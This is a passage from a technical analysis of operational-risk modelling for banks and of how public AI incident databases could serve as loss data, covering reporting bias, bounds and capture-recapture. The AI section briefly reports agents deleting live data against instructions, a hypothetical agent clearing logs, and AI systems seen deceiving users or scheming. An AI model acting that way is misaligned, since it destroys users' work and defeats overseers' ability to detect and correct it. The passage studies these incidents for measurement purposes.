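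A bank could not estimate such a figure directly from its loss records. Five years of data have a 0.5% chance of including a year with losses that large, and a bank would need about 3,000 years of data for a 95% chance of including one. Estimating the 99.9% point of yearly losses with a standard error of 10% would take about 25,000 years of data if those losses have a Pareto tail with an index $\gamma$ of 2, and about 100,000 years if $\gamma$ is 1.

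Having more losses per year doesn't help, because the bank then has to estimate a rarer loss. When tails are heavy, the worst year in 1,000 is usually the result of one huge loss, so a bank with ten losses a year has to estimate the worst loss in 10,000, and a bank with 1,000 losses a year has to estimate the worst in a million. According to a 2009 paper by Cope and colleagues, cited in *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (Ballesteros Gómez, Garrido-Merchán and Pérez-Velasco, 2026), banks had to extrapolate up to a hundred times beyond the largest loss on record. Cope and colleagues recommended that supervisors consider a less extreme level.

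### Borrowing other banks' losses

External data is attractive because 200 banks with five years of records each provide 1,000 bank-years. But adding the years together is valid only if the banks are alike and their bad years don't coincide.

Banks got these data from the ORX consortium, which began in 2002, and from commercial databases. ORX members submit their losses of €20,000 or more in a common format and receive the pooled, anonymous records in return. Commercial databases such as SAS OpRisk Global Data collect losses from press reports, court records and regulators' announcements.

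A consortium's database covers only firms that survived to join it, so a loss like the one at Barings will hardly ever appear there. A press-based database would include Barings but miss most ordinary losses, since large losses are far more likely to make the news than small ones. This reporting bias can distort the tail badly. If a loss ten times as large is about three times as likely to become public, the chance of reporting grows roughly with the square root of the loss, and the tail index in the database is about 0.5 lower than the true one. Losses with a true index of 1.5, whose average is three times the threshold, would then look like losses with an index of 1, whose average is infinite. The distortion stops only at sizes where every loss becomes public.

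Internal records also had flaws. Dutta and Perry (2006), in *A Tale of Tails*, studied the losses that 23 institutions submitted to US regulators in 2004. The first years of data typically held far fewer losses than later ones, because the recording systems were new. Many losses were dated the last day of a month, quarter or year. There were more losses of $100,000 than of $90,000, probably because of rounding. Only ten of the 23 institutions described their data as complete above their own threshold, and the thresholds ranged from zero to $20,000 or more.

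A known threshold is the easiest of these defects to correct. Let $f$ be the density of all losses, $F$ the probability of a loss below a given size, and $u$ the threshold. A loss enters the record with probability $1-F(u)$. If the bank has $n$ recorded losses $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from $T$ years, the likelihood is

$$\mathcal{L}\;\propto\; e^{-\lambda T(1-F(u))}\,\bigl[\lambda T(1-F(u))\bigr]^n\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_i)}{1-F(u)}.$$

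The first part gives the reduced rate at which recorded losses arrive, $\lambda(1-F(u))$. In the second, dividing $f$ by $1-F(u)$ gives the density of losses large enough to be recorded. After fitting the severity distribution, the bank divides the recorded rate by $1-F(u)$ to get the full rate $\lambda$.

Peters and colleagues simulated a bank with 1,000 losses a year, drawn from a lognormal distribution with $\mu=10$ and $\sigma=2$. Its true 99.9% value at risk is about €459 million. The bank records only losses above a threshold of €20,000, about 519 a year. If it fits an ordinary lognormal distribution to those losses, ignoring the threshold, it gets $\sigma\approx1.2$ and a value at risk of about €140 million, less than a third of the true figure.

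But the correction requires guessing how many losses fell below the threshold, because the record contains no information about them. Peters and colleagues cut their simulated history into 200 five-year records and applied a method that the Basel Committee had used in 2014. The method matches the number of losses above €10,000 and the number and average size of those above €20,000. The estimated rate averaged 3,248 losses a year instead of 1,000, and the estimated value at risk averaged €1.06 billion. When they let the search cover a wider range of parameters, the average value at risk rose to €38 trillion, because a few of the records led to absurd fits. Dutta and Perry had the same problem with real data. At two of their institutions, the corrected lognormal fit implied that almost no losses were above the $10,000 threshold, and they had to raise the threshold until the fit looked sensible.

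Differences in firm size call for another adjustment. In the 2007 model the number of events grows in proportion to exposure, but the size of each event need not. A 2000 article by Shih, Samad-Khan and Medapa, *Is the Size of an Operational Loss Related to Firm Size?*, proposed a power law, in which a typical loss is proportional to $R^{a}$, with $R$ the firm's revenue. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope $a$, which a regression can estimate. A bank then rescales another firm's loss by

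$$X_{\text{scaled}} = X\left(\frac{R_{\text{own}}}{R_{\text{other}}}\right)^{a}.$$

If $a=0.2$, for example, a €10 million loss at a firm ten times as large scales to €6.3 million, whereas scaling in direct proportion would give €1 million. In the article's data, firm size explained only about 5% of the variation in losses. A reporting threshold also flattens the estimated slope, because it excludes a larger share of small firms' losses than of large firms' losses.

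### Tails with an infinite average

The best-known evidence on the tails is from Moscadelli's *The modelling of operational risk* (2004), which analysed more than 47,000 losses that the Basel Committee had collected from 89 banks in 2002. Moscadelli pooled the banks' losses within each of the eight business lines and compared conventional distributions with models from extreme value theory, which described the largest losses well. This theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold nearly follow a single family, the generalised Pareto distribution. Its far tail behaves like the Pareto model, with a tail index $\gamma$.

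Chen and Wang (2024) report in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that the estimated indices ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six of the eight were below 1, which implies an infinite average loss, and two of those six were below 1 by a statistically significant margin. Later studies that Chen and Wang cite put the index for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7.

Dutta and Perry give a formula that turns an index into a capital figure. If a bank has $N$ losses a year above a threshold $\tau$, and the tail follows a power law, then

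$$\text{capital}\approx\tau\,(1000\,N)^{1/\gamma}.$$

For a bank with ten losses a year above $1 million, that gives:

| Tail index $\gamma$ | Capital at 99.9% |
|---|---|
| 2 | $100 million |
| 1.2 | $2.2 billion |
| 1 | $10 billion |
| 0.7 | about $520 billion |

The last three rows span Moscadelli's range. Sampling error alone can greatly change where a bank falls in this table. An index estimated at 1 from 50 tail losses has a standard error of about 0.14, and moving the estimate by one standard error in either direction gives capital of $3 billion or $45 billion.

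When losses have an infinite average, the value at risk of a whole bank can also exceed the sum over its parts, as Shevchenko and Peters warned. For two independent and identical units with $\gamma=2$, the combined value at risk far out in the tail is about 1.4 times that of one unit. With $\gamma=0.7$, it is about 2.7 times, which is more than the sum of the two. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin raised this among the consequences of such models for risk management in their 2006 paper *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, and also described how a single loss can then ruin a bank.

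The infinite averages may be artifacts of the data or the method. Nešlehová and colleagues considered contaminated data a major concern, and pooling 89 different banks breaks the assumption that all losses come from one distribution. Dutta and Perry cite simulation studies in which extreme value methods overestimated the heaviness of the tail when the losses were really lognormal, even in fairly large samples.

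Another objection to infinite-average models is that the world contains only a finite amount of money. Chen and Wang accept this, but reply that such models often fit the observed losses better, and that capping them can give varying or misleading results. For example, with $\gamma=0.7$ and a threshold of €1 million, a cap of €1 billion gives an average loss of €24 million, while a cap of €10 billion gives about €50 million, so the average depends heavily on the choice of cap. Moscadelli's figures can't settle whether the averages are infinite, since $\gamma$ was clearly below 1 for only two of the eight business lines.

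### The same losses, very different capital

To test the choice of distribution, Dutta and Perry fitted a range of severity models to data from each of the seven institutions with at least 1,000 losses of $10,000 or more. They simulated a million years of losses with each model to find the 99.9th percentile, and called a capital figure reasonable if it was below 3% of the institution's assets.

| Severity model | Fit to the data | Capital |
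|---|---|---|
| Exponential, gamma, Weibull | Rejected at virtually all institutions | Low |
| Truncated lognormal | Acceptable at most | Unreasonable at three |
| Loglogistic, generalised Pareto | Mixed to acceptable | Unreasonable at almost all |
| Extreme value tail | Acceptable at most | Reasonable at only two, above total assets at three |
| g-and-h | Good at all seven, judged by eye | Median 0.79% of assets |
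| Resampling of past losses | Exact by construction | Median 0.27% of assets |

The g-and-h distribution, which they favour, starts from a standard normal variable $Z$ and stretches it:

$$X=A+B\,\frac{e^{gZ}-1}{g}\,e^{hZ^2/2}.$$

The parameter $g$ makes the distribution lopsided and $h$ makes its tail heavier, while $A$ and $B$ set its location and scale. Because $g$ and $h$ can vary separately, the model can fit both the many small losses and the few large ones.

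Dutta and Perry conclude that banks can model operational risk and that the g-and-h gives consistent results. Their evidence for the second claim is weaker than it looks. They checked the g-and-h's fit only with plots of fitted against observed losses, because they found a formal test too complex to compute. They also ranked models partly by whether the capital looked plausible. Their 3% limit was about eight times the median that banks using their own models had reported to regulators, but they would still have rejected the correct model as unrealistic for a bank that truly faced losses on the scale of its assets. They call the limit arbitrary but say that raising it to 10% would change little.

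Their results show that a goodness-of-fit test can't determine the capital figure. For several institutions, some models gave a capital requirement of a small percentage of the bank's assets and others gave more than its total assets, although all of them had passed the same tests on the same losses. Resampling avoids choosing a distribution, but then no simulated loss can be larger than the largest one on record.

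Even within one distribution, a small change in a parameter can greatly change the estimate of extreme losses. Peters and colleagues simulated a medium-sized bank with 990 ordinary losses a year and ten lognormal ones. Raising $\sigma$ for those ten from 2.5 to 2.8 increased the average yearly loss from €136 million to €181 million, but the 99.9% value at risk rose from €1.8 billion to €5.5 billion. *Bank capital for operational risk* reports that small changes in the data also had dramatic effects on the output of banks' actual models.

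### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to end the advanced measurement approach. According to its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the models were inherently complex, and banks' modelling practices differed so widely that nobody could compare the results. These differences made capital ratios more variable and eroded confidence in them. One formula would replace both the models and the older flat charges. In a press release, the Basel Committee (2016) described the formula as balancing simplicity, comparability and sensitivity to risk.

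The complaint about comparability is hard to dispute, given what Dutta and Perry had found ten years earlier. When two banks reported different capital figures, a supervisor couldn't tell whether their risks differed or only their modelling choices. A bank also gained by picking whichever acceptable model gave the lower figure. Peters and colleagues, who wanted to keep the models, concede that complex models encourage this kind of gaming.

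The final standard of December 2017 kept the idea but changed the formula. It starts from the business indicator, a measure of the bank's size built from items of income and expense. The bank takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of the rest. Above the first €1 billion, it multiplies the result $B$ by a factor based on its losses:

$$\text{multiplier}=\ln\!\left(e-1+\left(\frac{15\,\bar L}{B}\right)^{0.8}\right),$$

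where $\bar L$ is its average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion has $B$ = €270 million. If it lost €18 million a year on average, the multiplier is exactly 1. Had it lost twice as much, its capital would rise to €335 million, and with no losses at all it would fall to €146 million. The formula has no distribution, no tail index and no experts.

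National regulators may also fix the multiplier at 1 for every bank, as the EU and the UK chose to do. A bank's loss record there has no effect on this charge.

The Committee set a start date of January 2022, then postponed it by a year during the pandemic. Canada introduced the standard in 2023, Japan in 2024 for its internationally active banks, and the EU in January 2025. The UK scheduled it for January 2027. US regulators proposed a version in 2023 but did not adopt it in that form.

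### The case for keeping the models

Peters and colleagues tested the 2016 proposal in simulations. They held a bank's size and true risk constant and applied the proposed formula to 1,000 years of random losses. Capital could more than double from one year to the next, so two banks with identical risks could face requirements that differed by a factor of two. When the loss distribution had heavier tails, capital sometimes reached three or four times its long-run average. The formula was meant to produce stable and comparable requirements, but it did not do so in these simulations. Staff at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse similarly found in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016) that the proposed charge generally varied more across banks than capital from models fitted to loss data.

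They also complained that the proposal used only one of the four inputs that Basel II had required, internal losses. A bank that improved its controls would see no reduction in capital until its old losses dropped out of the ten-year average, and a bank that foresaw a new kind of fraud would have no way to reflect it in its capital. Banks would also have a reason to record fewer losses, or to book them under another type of risk.

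One proposal was to standardise the models rather than abolish them. Every bank would use the same 56 risk cells, a Poisson distribution for frequency and a generalised gamma distribution for severity, which includes the lognormal and other common choices as special cases. A regression would let the parameters depend on control measurements such as system downtime. Standardisation would remove much of the banks' freedom to choose a convenient model.

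A Bayesian model wouldn't remove the shortage of data. Of the 23 institutions in the 2004 collection, 16 had fewer than 1,000 losses, and half of those had fewer than about 200. Most of the other seven had more than 300 losses in only three business lines or two event types. Records like these leave most of the 56 combinations of business line and event type nearly empty, so the estimate rests on the prior and the experts. In their simulations, Peters and colleagues also compare the formula with a value at risk that they could compute because they knew the true parameters. A real bank has to estimate its value at risk, and their own exercise with five-year records shows how poor that estimate can be.

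Their criticism of instability applies less to the final 2017 standard, because it dropped the extra weights in the 2016 formula, which counted losses above €10 million twice and gave further weight to those above €100 million. Their complaint about lost information applies more strongly than before in the EU and the UK, where the charge is now stable because it does not depend on losses at all.

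### Modelling since the withdrawal

Banks still use loss models for stress tests, internal capital planning and dividing capital among business lines. Much of the current research examines the models' independence assumptions. Ballesteros Gómez and colleagues, two of whom work at Banco Santander as well as in academia, question the assumption that the number of losses in a year is unrelated to their size. Losses may become both more frequent and larger in a crisis.

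Their model, from May 2026, links frequency and severity in three ways. A hidden level of stress carries over from year to year, so a bad period lasts. Each year's events raise the expected number in later years, as when one discovered fraud leads investigators to others. The shocks to frequency and severity are also linked, most strongly at the extremes. In their simulated bank, when the frequency shock is extremely high, there is about a 59% probability that the severity shock is extreme too.

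They generated fifteen years of data from this model, with about 925 losses in a single risk cell, and fitted three models to them. They compared the models by expected shortfall, the average loss in the years that exceed the value at risk. At the 99.9% level, the new model's figure is 16% higher than that of the standard model, which assumes independence. At 99.995%, or one year in 20,000, it is 43% higher. This means the standard model's figure is 30% too low at that level, although the paper puts the underestimate at about 40%. A simpler model, in which one normally distributed stress factor drives both frequency and severity, gives almost the same figure as the standard one at the most extreme level, because joint extremes become vanishingly rare in it.

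The paper's percentages are more useful than its amounts, because the unit of the amounts is probably wrong. The paper gives an expected shortfall of 37.9 million for the standard model at 99.9%. But the simulated bank has about 62 losses a year of at least 500,000 each, which total at least 31 million in an average year. The typical loss is several times larger than that minimum, so the losses in an average year would exceed 37.9 million.

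The data came from the same model that performed best, so the exercise measures how much error comes from ignoring this kind of dependence where it exists. Ballesteros Gómez and colleagues say the next step is a test on real bank losses. Even if we accept the 16% error at the regulatory level, it is small compared with the differences that Dutta and Perry found between severity distributions.

The problem of infinite averages also remains. The prior used by Ballesteros Gómez and colleagues allows tail indices down to 0.5, although they describe it as ruling out infinite averages, which occur when the index is below 1. After 925 losses, their estimate is about 1.4 and an index below 1 is very unlikely. But as in the 2007 Pareto model, even a tiny probability of such an index makes the expected shortfall infinite. A million simulated years give a finite number only because the simulation almost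 never draws an index that low.

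## Public AI incident databases as industry data

The industry prior in the 2007 model requires an event count and an exposure for each firm. Public AI incident databases, compiled by volunteers and software that scans the news, contain event counts but no exposures.

### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database lists alleged harms and near harms that involve an AI system. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors group all reports of one event under a single incident. In spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Only 123 named people made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most of them submit what they happen to read. Two years earlier the group was even smaller, and four people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents then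 in the database, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025).

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on news articles rather than submissions. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and irrelevant news. In spring 2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so a lawsuit or a long feature that appears months after an event can enter as a new incident. Stories that describe a trend or several cases at once also get through. The AI Incident Database has a milder form of this problem, because its editors sometimes put related events under one title, and a single entry can represent one victim or hundreds.

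The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) database also relies on voluntary submissions that reviewers check. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, but it lists controversies too, such as Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator. It had 905 entries in May 2024.

In *Whose Risks Count?* (September 2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues pooled all three databases. They removed hazards, merged records that shared an article, and used language models to compare similar records dated within 45 days of each other. They counted lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. In doubtful cases they kept records separate, accepting some duplicates to avoid erasing incidents. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together supplied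 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor.

The imbalance between databases can be even greater on a single topic. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. An analyst who wants only human-reviewed entries has to exclude most of these cases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) left the monitor out, partly because its curation is automatic.

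### A registry for agents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists only incidents involving AI agents and similar autonomous systems. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the older databases, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, all made public between 2022 and September 2026. A campaign counts as one record even if it has thousands of victims.

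The registry separates actual harm from demonstrations that harm is possible, which the AI Incident Database does not do consistently. Only 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve actual harm, but that percentage depends mostly on where the records came from. Harm occurred in just five of the 285 records that are researchers' demonstrations or vulnerabilities disclosed by researchers or vendors, compared with 179 of the 202 that are attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker. If security researchers publish twice as many demonstrations next year, the percentage will fall even if agents become no safer.

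The same mix of sources can exaggerate the link between autonomy and harm. Among generative systems that acted on their own output, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involve harm, compared with 8% for assistants that work under a user's direction. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are demonstrations or disclosed vulnerabilities, whereas 33 of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents are attacks or failures in real use.

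Kumar and colleagues state that none of their counts estimates incidence, the rate at which failures occur in use. They disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents. Their statement about incidence is more credible because an overstated failure rate would benefit their employer.

### How an event gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass to enter an incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Suppose a coding agent deletes some customer records at a small company. Someone has to notice that the records are gone and work out that the agent, rather than a colleague or a faulty disk, deleted them. The evidence has to survive, and it may not if the agent also cleared the logs. The company has to tell somebody outside, though it has little to gain. A journalist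 or volunteer has to pick the story up, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Most such cases probably go no further than disclosure. In one famous exception, an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The story first became public on the social network X.

The pass rates of the six stages multiply, so 26% of events reach the database if 80% pass each stage, but fewer than 5% do if 60% pass each stage. If two equally common kinds of failure had these pass rates, the first would appear in the database 5.6 times as often as the second.

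Incident databases over-represent sudden, dramatic and novel harms to identifiable people, particularly English speakers with access to the press. They are likely to record a chatbot that shocks an American user or a fatal crash of a self-driving car. They seldom record harms that are slow, spread thinly or hard to trace to an AI system. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

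Li and colleagues add that cumulative harms have no single event to report, and that employees and students hide their unauthorised use of AI. They also expect under-reporting of failures in design, development and testing, since companies have little incentive to publish them. This matters for frontier AI because a developer may first see a dangerous behaviour in those phases. Of their 499 incidents, 198 involved malicious use and 13 involved a failure of safety guardrails. The true ratio could be very different, because deepfake scams are more likely to make the news than guardrail failures.

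Incidents that do enter the database often enter it late. For incidents with both dates, Allmendinger and colleagues found a median of 117 days between the start of the harm and the date under which the database lists it. For a quarter of them, the gap was more than 485 days. A new model will therefore look safer in its first months than it is, and an analyst who updates a prior every quarter will keep undercounting recent failures because many are not yet in the database.

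Social media posts can reveal incidents that the news misses. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for screenshots and shared transcripts in which AI systems appeared to deceive users or pursue goals against their instructions. They identified 698 incidents in the six months to March 2026, more than the Agent Incident Registry found in almost five years, though the definitions differ. They argue that such incidents tend to be missing from news-based databases because they are technical and rarely end in a death.

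### Trying to fit the prior

Calculating a gamma prior from incident counts is easy. In May 2024 the six companies that appeared most often as deployers in the AI Incident Database were Tesla (39 incidents), Facebook (36), Google (28), Amazon (21), OpenAI (20) and Cruise (12). The mean is 26 and the variance is 106. If all six had the same exposure, chance would account for 26 of that variance. The remaining 80 would give a prior with $\alpha = 26^2/80 \approx 8.5$ and $\beta = 80/26 \approx 3.1$.

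The arithmetic is correct, but the result is meaningless. Cruise ran a fleet of 950 robotaxis, while Facebook had billions of users. The six companies' exposures also have no common unit, since Tesla's is miles driven and OpenAI's is conversations. The companies come from the top of a ranking, so the fit leaves out every firm with few incidents or none. Many incidents also can't be matched to a firm. In the pool of 9,001, 1,706 of the 3,828 cases of malicious use have no recorded provider or deployer.

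An analyst could restrict the comparison to chatbots and measure exposure in conversations. Developers rarely publish conversation totals, but even if they did, the analyst would not know the reporting probability and could not estimate it from the incident counts.

Let the true number of events be Poisson with mean $V\lambda$, where $V$ is the exposure and $\lambda$ the rate per unit. Each event enters the database with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of $r$ recorded events is then a sum over every possible true number $n$:

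$$P(R=r)=\sum_{n\ge r} e^{-V\lambda}\frac{(V\lambda)^n}{n!}\binom{n}{r}p^r(1-p)^{n-r}=e^{-pV\lambda}\,\frac{(pV\lambda)^r}{r!}.$$

The right-hand side follows from substituting $n=r+k$, where $k$ is the number of unrecorded events. The terms in $k$ sum to $e^{(1-p)V\lambda}$, which turns the factor $e^{-V\lambda}$ into $e^{-pV\lambda}$. So the recorded count is also Poisson, with mean $pV\lambda$, and the three unknowns appear only as a product. Halving $p$ and doubling $\lambda$, for example, leaves the probability of every recorded count unchanged. More years of data make the estimate of the product more precise, but they cannot separate $p$, $V$ and $\lambda$.

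Three invented systems, each with an expected 12 recorded failures a year, show how much this matters:

| System | Sessions per year | Failures per million sessions | Actual failures | Reporting probability | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, widely used | 1 billion | 0.12 | 120 | 10% | 12 |
| Dangerous, little used | 1 million | 120 | 120 | 10% | 12 |
| Widely used, rarely reported | 1 billion | 12 | 12,000 | 0.1% | 12 |

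The systems' failure rates differ by a factor of up to 1,000, but a database that records 12 failures for each system cannot help a user choose between them.

A Bayesian model will still produce a posterior for $\lambda$ if the analyst supplies priors for $p$ and $V$, but the width of that posterior will depend almost entirely on those priors. Suppose the analyst knows $p$ to within a factor of ten in either direction and $V$ to within a factor of two, both with 95% probability. With 12 recorded events and little prior knowledge of $\lambda$, the estimate of $\lambda$ is good to within a factor of about 11.8. With a hundred times as many events, the factor falls only to 11.1.

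Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid the problem by estimating trends. If $p$ is the same in two periods, it cancels from the ratio of the two counts, and the analyst needs only the growth in exposure to estimate the change in the failure rate. If recorded incidents triple while use doubles, for example, the failure rate has risen by 50%. But if growing press interest has also made each failure 50% more likely to be reported, the rate hasn't changed. They applied the approach to chatbot conversations about self-harm, using company figures as well as incident reports. They could not get an estimate for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and failed attacks go unreported.

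Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared their incident count with the number of posts discussing scheming, a rough measure of attention. Over the six months, monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold and posts rose 1.7-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves a 2.9-fold increase that attention may not explain. But the use of agents presumably grew too, and without a figure for that growth, the increase in the failure rate is unknown.

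### Bounds on what went unreported

The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification, which gives the range of values consistent with the data instead of a single estimate. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose it for incident databases but do not apply it. In their proposal, the range would widen as the share of unreported incidents rises.

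With 12 failures recorded in a billion sessions and an unreported share of at most $\rho$, the true number of failures lies between 12 and $12/(1-\rho)$.

| Highest plausible unreported share | Possible failures | Possible rate per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 to 24 | 0.012 to 0.024 |
| 90% | 12 to 120 | 0.012 to 0.12 |
| 99% | 12 to 1,200 | 0.012 to 1.2 |
| 99.9% | 12 to 12,000 | 0.012 to 12 |
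| No limit | 12 to 1 billion | 0.012 to 1 million |

In the last row, the data rule out almost nothing, since every session could have failed. The ranges in the other rows are narrower only because of an assumption about $\rho$, which cannot be tested with the database.

Bounds are more useful when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a customer will accept one failure per million sessions, or 1,000 in a billion. The system meets that standard if the database catches at least 1.2% of failures, or about 2% after allowing for chance variation in a count as small as 12. People who disagree about the exact reporting probability may still agree that it is above 2%, or that no one knows whether it is.

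Uncertainty about reporting also affects comparisons between systems. If one system has 40 recorded failures per billion sessions and another has 10, the first looks four times as dangerous. But if the reporting probability for each system could be anywhere between 5% and 20%, the true ratio of their failure rates lies between 1 and 16. At the low end, the two systems fail equally often. A slightly wider range for the reporting probability would allow the opposite ranking, and such a range is easy to imagine if one of the two companies is famous.

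Even the lower bound of 12 holds only if the entries are separate, real events caused by the AI system. The AI Incident Database accepts allegations, and one event can have several entries in the OECD monitor. Mengesha and colleagues still consider the databases a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because under-reporting is much larger than double counting.

Srivastava and Sah write that an analyst also needs denominators, meaning the number of deployments that the incidents came from. Their main example has no denominator. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software update, and from this loss Srivastava and Sah infer a 98% probability of failure per update. They put this single loss into a formula for the average loss, which leaves out all the updates that went well.

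### Counting the unseen by comparing lists

Capture-recapture promises to estimate the missing events from the data alone. Biologists use it to count animals, and epidemiologists to count patients missing from disease registers. It needs two lists of the same kind of event. If list A has $n_A$ events, list B has $n_B$ and $m$ events are on both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}.$$

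List B can be used to test how complete list A is. If A contains 20% of the events on B, it probably contains 20% of all events. This works only if being on one list makes an event neither more nor less likely to be on the other.

Suppose there are 1,000 true failures. List A records 200 of them (20%) and list B independently records 150 (15%), so 30 are on both. The estimated total is $200\times150/30=1{,}000$, which is correct.

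Now suppose both lists rely on the news, which covers only 250 of the 1,000 failures. List A includes 80% of those and list B 60%. The lists are as long as before, but 120 events are now on both.

| | Independent lists | Lists that rely on the same news |
|---|---|---|
| Events on list A | 200 | 200 |
| Events on list B | 150 | 150 |
| Events on both | 30 | 120 |
| Different events seen | 320 | 230 |
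| Estimated total | 1,000 | 250 |
| Margin of error (95%) | about ±300 | about ±13 |
| True total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The method correctly estimates the number of failures in the news but leaves out the other 750. Worse, the margin of error shrinks, because it depends on the overlap between the two databases, and a large overlap is taken as evidence of good coverage. An analyst would conclude that the databases together hold 92% of all failures, when they hold 23%.

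The actual databases resemble the second column. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC are linked more directly, since AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents that Agarwal and Nene examined. Kumar and colleagues had 115 duplicates but declined to attempt such an estimate. They explained that because their sources overlap and are not random samples, the duplicates cannot be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found.

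Missed matches have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If the analyst recognises only 60 of the 120 shared events, perhaps because one database has split an event into several entries or folded it into a composite story, the estimate doubles to 500. This is closer to the truth only because the two errors partly cancel.

A third list would help only if it found events by some route other than the news. Statistical models for three or more lists can correct for some dependence between them, but they cannot recover events that had no chance of appearing on any list. Posts on X are one possible source, though not a fully independent one, since the Replit case went from X into the news. When lists share more events than chance would produce, the estimate tends to be too low, but an analyst who matches events carefully can still treat it as a rough minimum.

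### What companies tell their investors

Corporate filings are a possible separate source of data on both incidents and their costs. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. In November 2026 Allmendinger and colleagues compared their 9,001 incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after.

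For half of those incidents (950), the company mentioned the relevant type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. For 845 it mentioned the risk both times, for 99 only afterwards, and for seven only beforehand. Filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes, false outputs and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

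These percentages make the companies' disclosure look better than it is, because a filing only has to mention the right type of risk to count as a match. In a sample of 94 matched incidents, nearly half of the matches rested on a general statement, such as Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed". The companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), even though all were already in a public database, so filings are of little use as a second list of incidents.

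Disclosure can also change independently of failures. At the end of 2022, 13% of the companies mentioned any harm from AI, and by the third quarter of 2026, 57% did. When a company began to mention a risk, it had had an incident of that type within the previous year in only 6% of cases. Most companies began at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. If the press reacted in the same way, the probability that an incident was reported rose over those years, which would explain part of any growth in the incident count.

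The study has no cost data. When a filing omits an incident's type of risk, the incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may not have disclosed the cost. A bank's loss database has an amount in every row, and an analyst cannot fit a severity distribution without amounts. The incident databases do not supply enough of them either. Agarwal and Nene found it hard to judge severity from either of the two databases they studied, and Kumar and colleagues excluded financial losses from their analysis because too few sources reported them.

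Public loss amounts often come from court cases, such as the $650 million that Meta paid to settle a privacy suit over face recognition. These cases are selected from the largest losses, which would make the tail look too heavy, as it does in press-based databases of bank losses. The amounts are also what the company paid, which is the right quantity for a developer or insurer estimating the company's own losses. A regulator concerned with harm to the public would need a measure of that harm, which neither the filings nor the databases provide for disinformation and similar harms.

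## Chatbot conversations about self-harm, counted from public reports and from company figures

To separate the failure rate from exposure and reporting probability, an analyst needs outside figures for two of the three. Mengesha and colleagues construct such figures for one kind of failure, in which a chatbot responds badly to someone thinking about suicide or self-harm, and compare 2024 with 2025.

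### Fixing what to count

The method starts from a "monitoring question" with four parts. The subject here is conversations between US users and conversational AI systems, including ChatGPT, companion apps and voice assistants. The exposure, or opportunity for harm, is the subset of those conversations in which the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The countable event is a conversation in which the system encourages such thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them. The period is a calendar year.

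The result depends on what counts as an event. A count of deaths would be far smaller than a count of conversations, and under the banking rule on common causes, all the failures of one model version might count as a single event.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure from the best available evidence and assigns each estimate to one of four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, Tier 2 combines partial sources, and Tier 3 relies on experts to give a plausible range. In Tier 4, the analyst gives no estimate. The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. Nobody publishes a full count of chatbot conversations about self-harm, so both estimates are Tier 2.

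### Two entries, then twelve

For a lower bound, Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and checked the matches by hand. They also searched the OECD monitor.

| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Of these, cases of individual people | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
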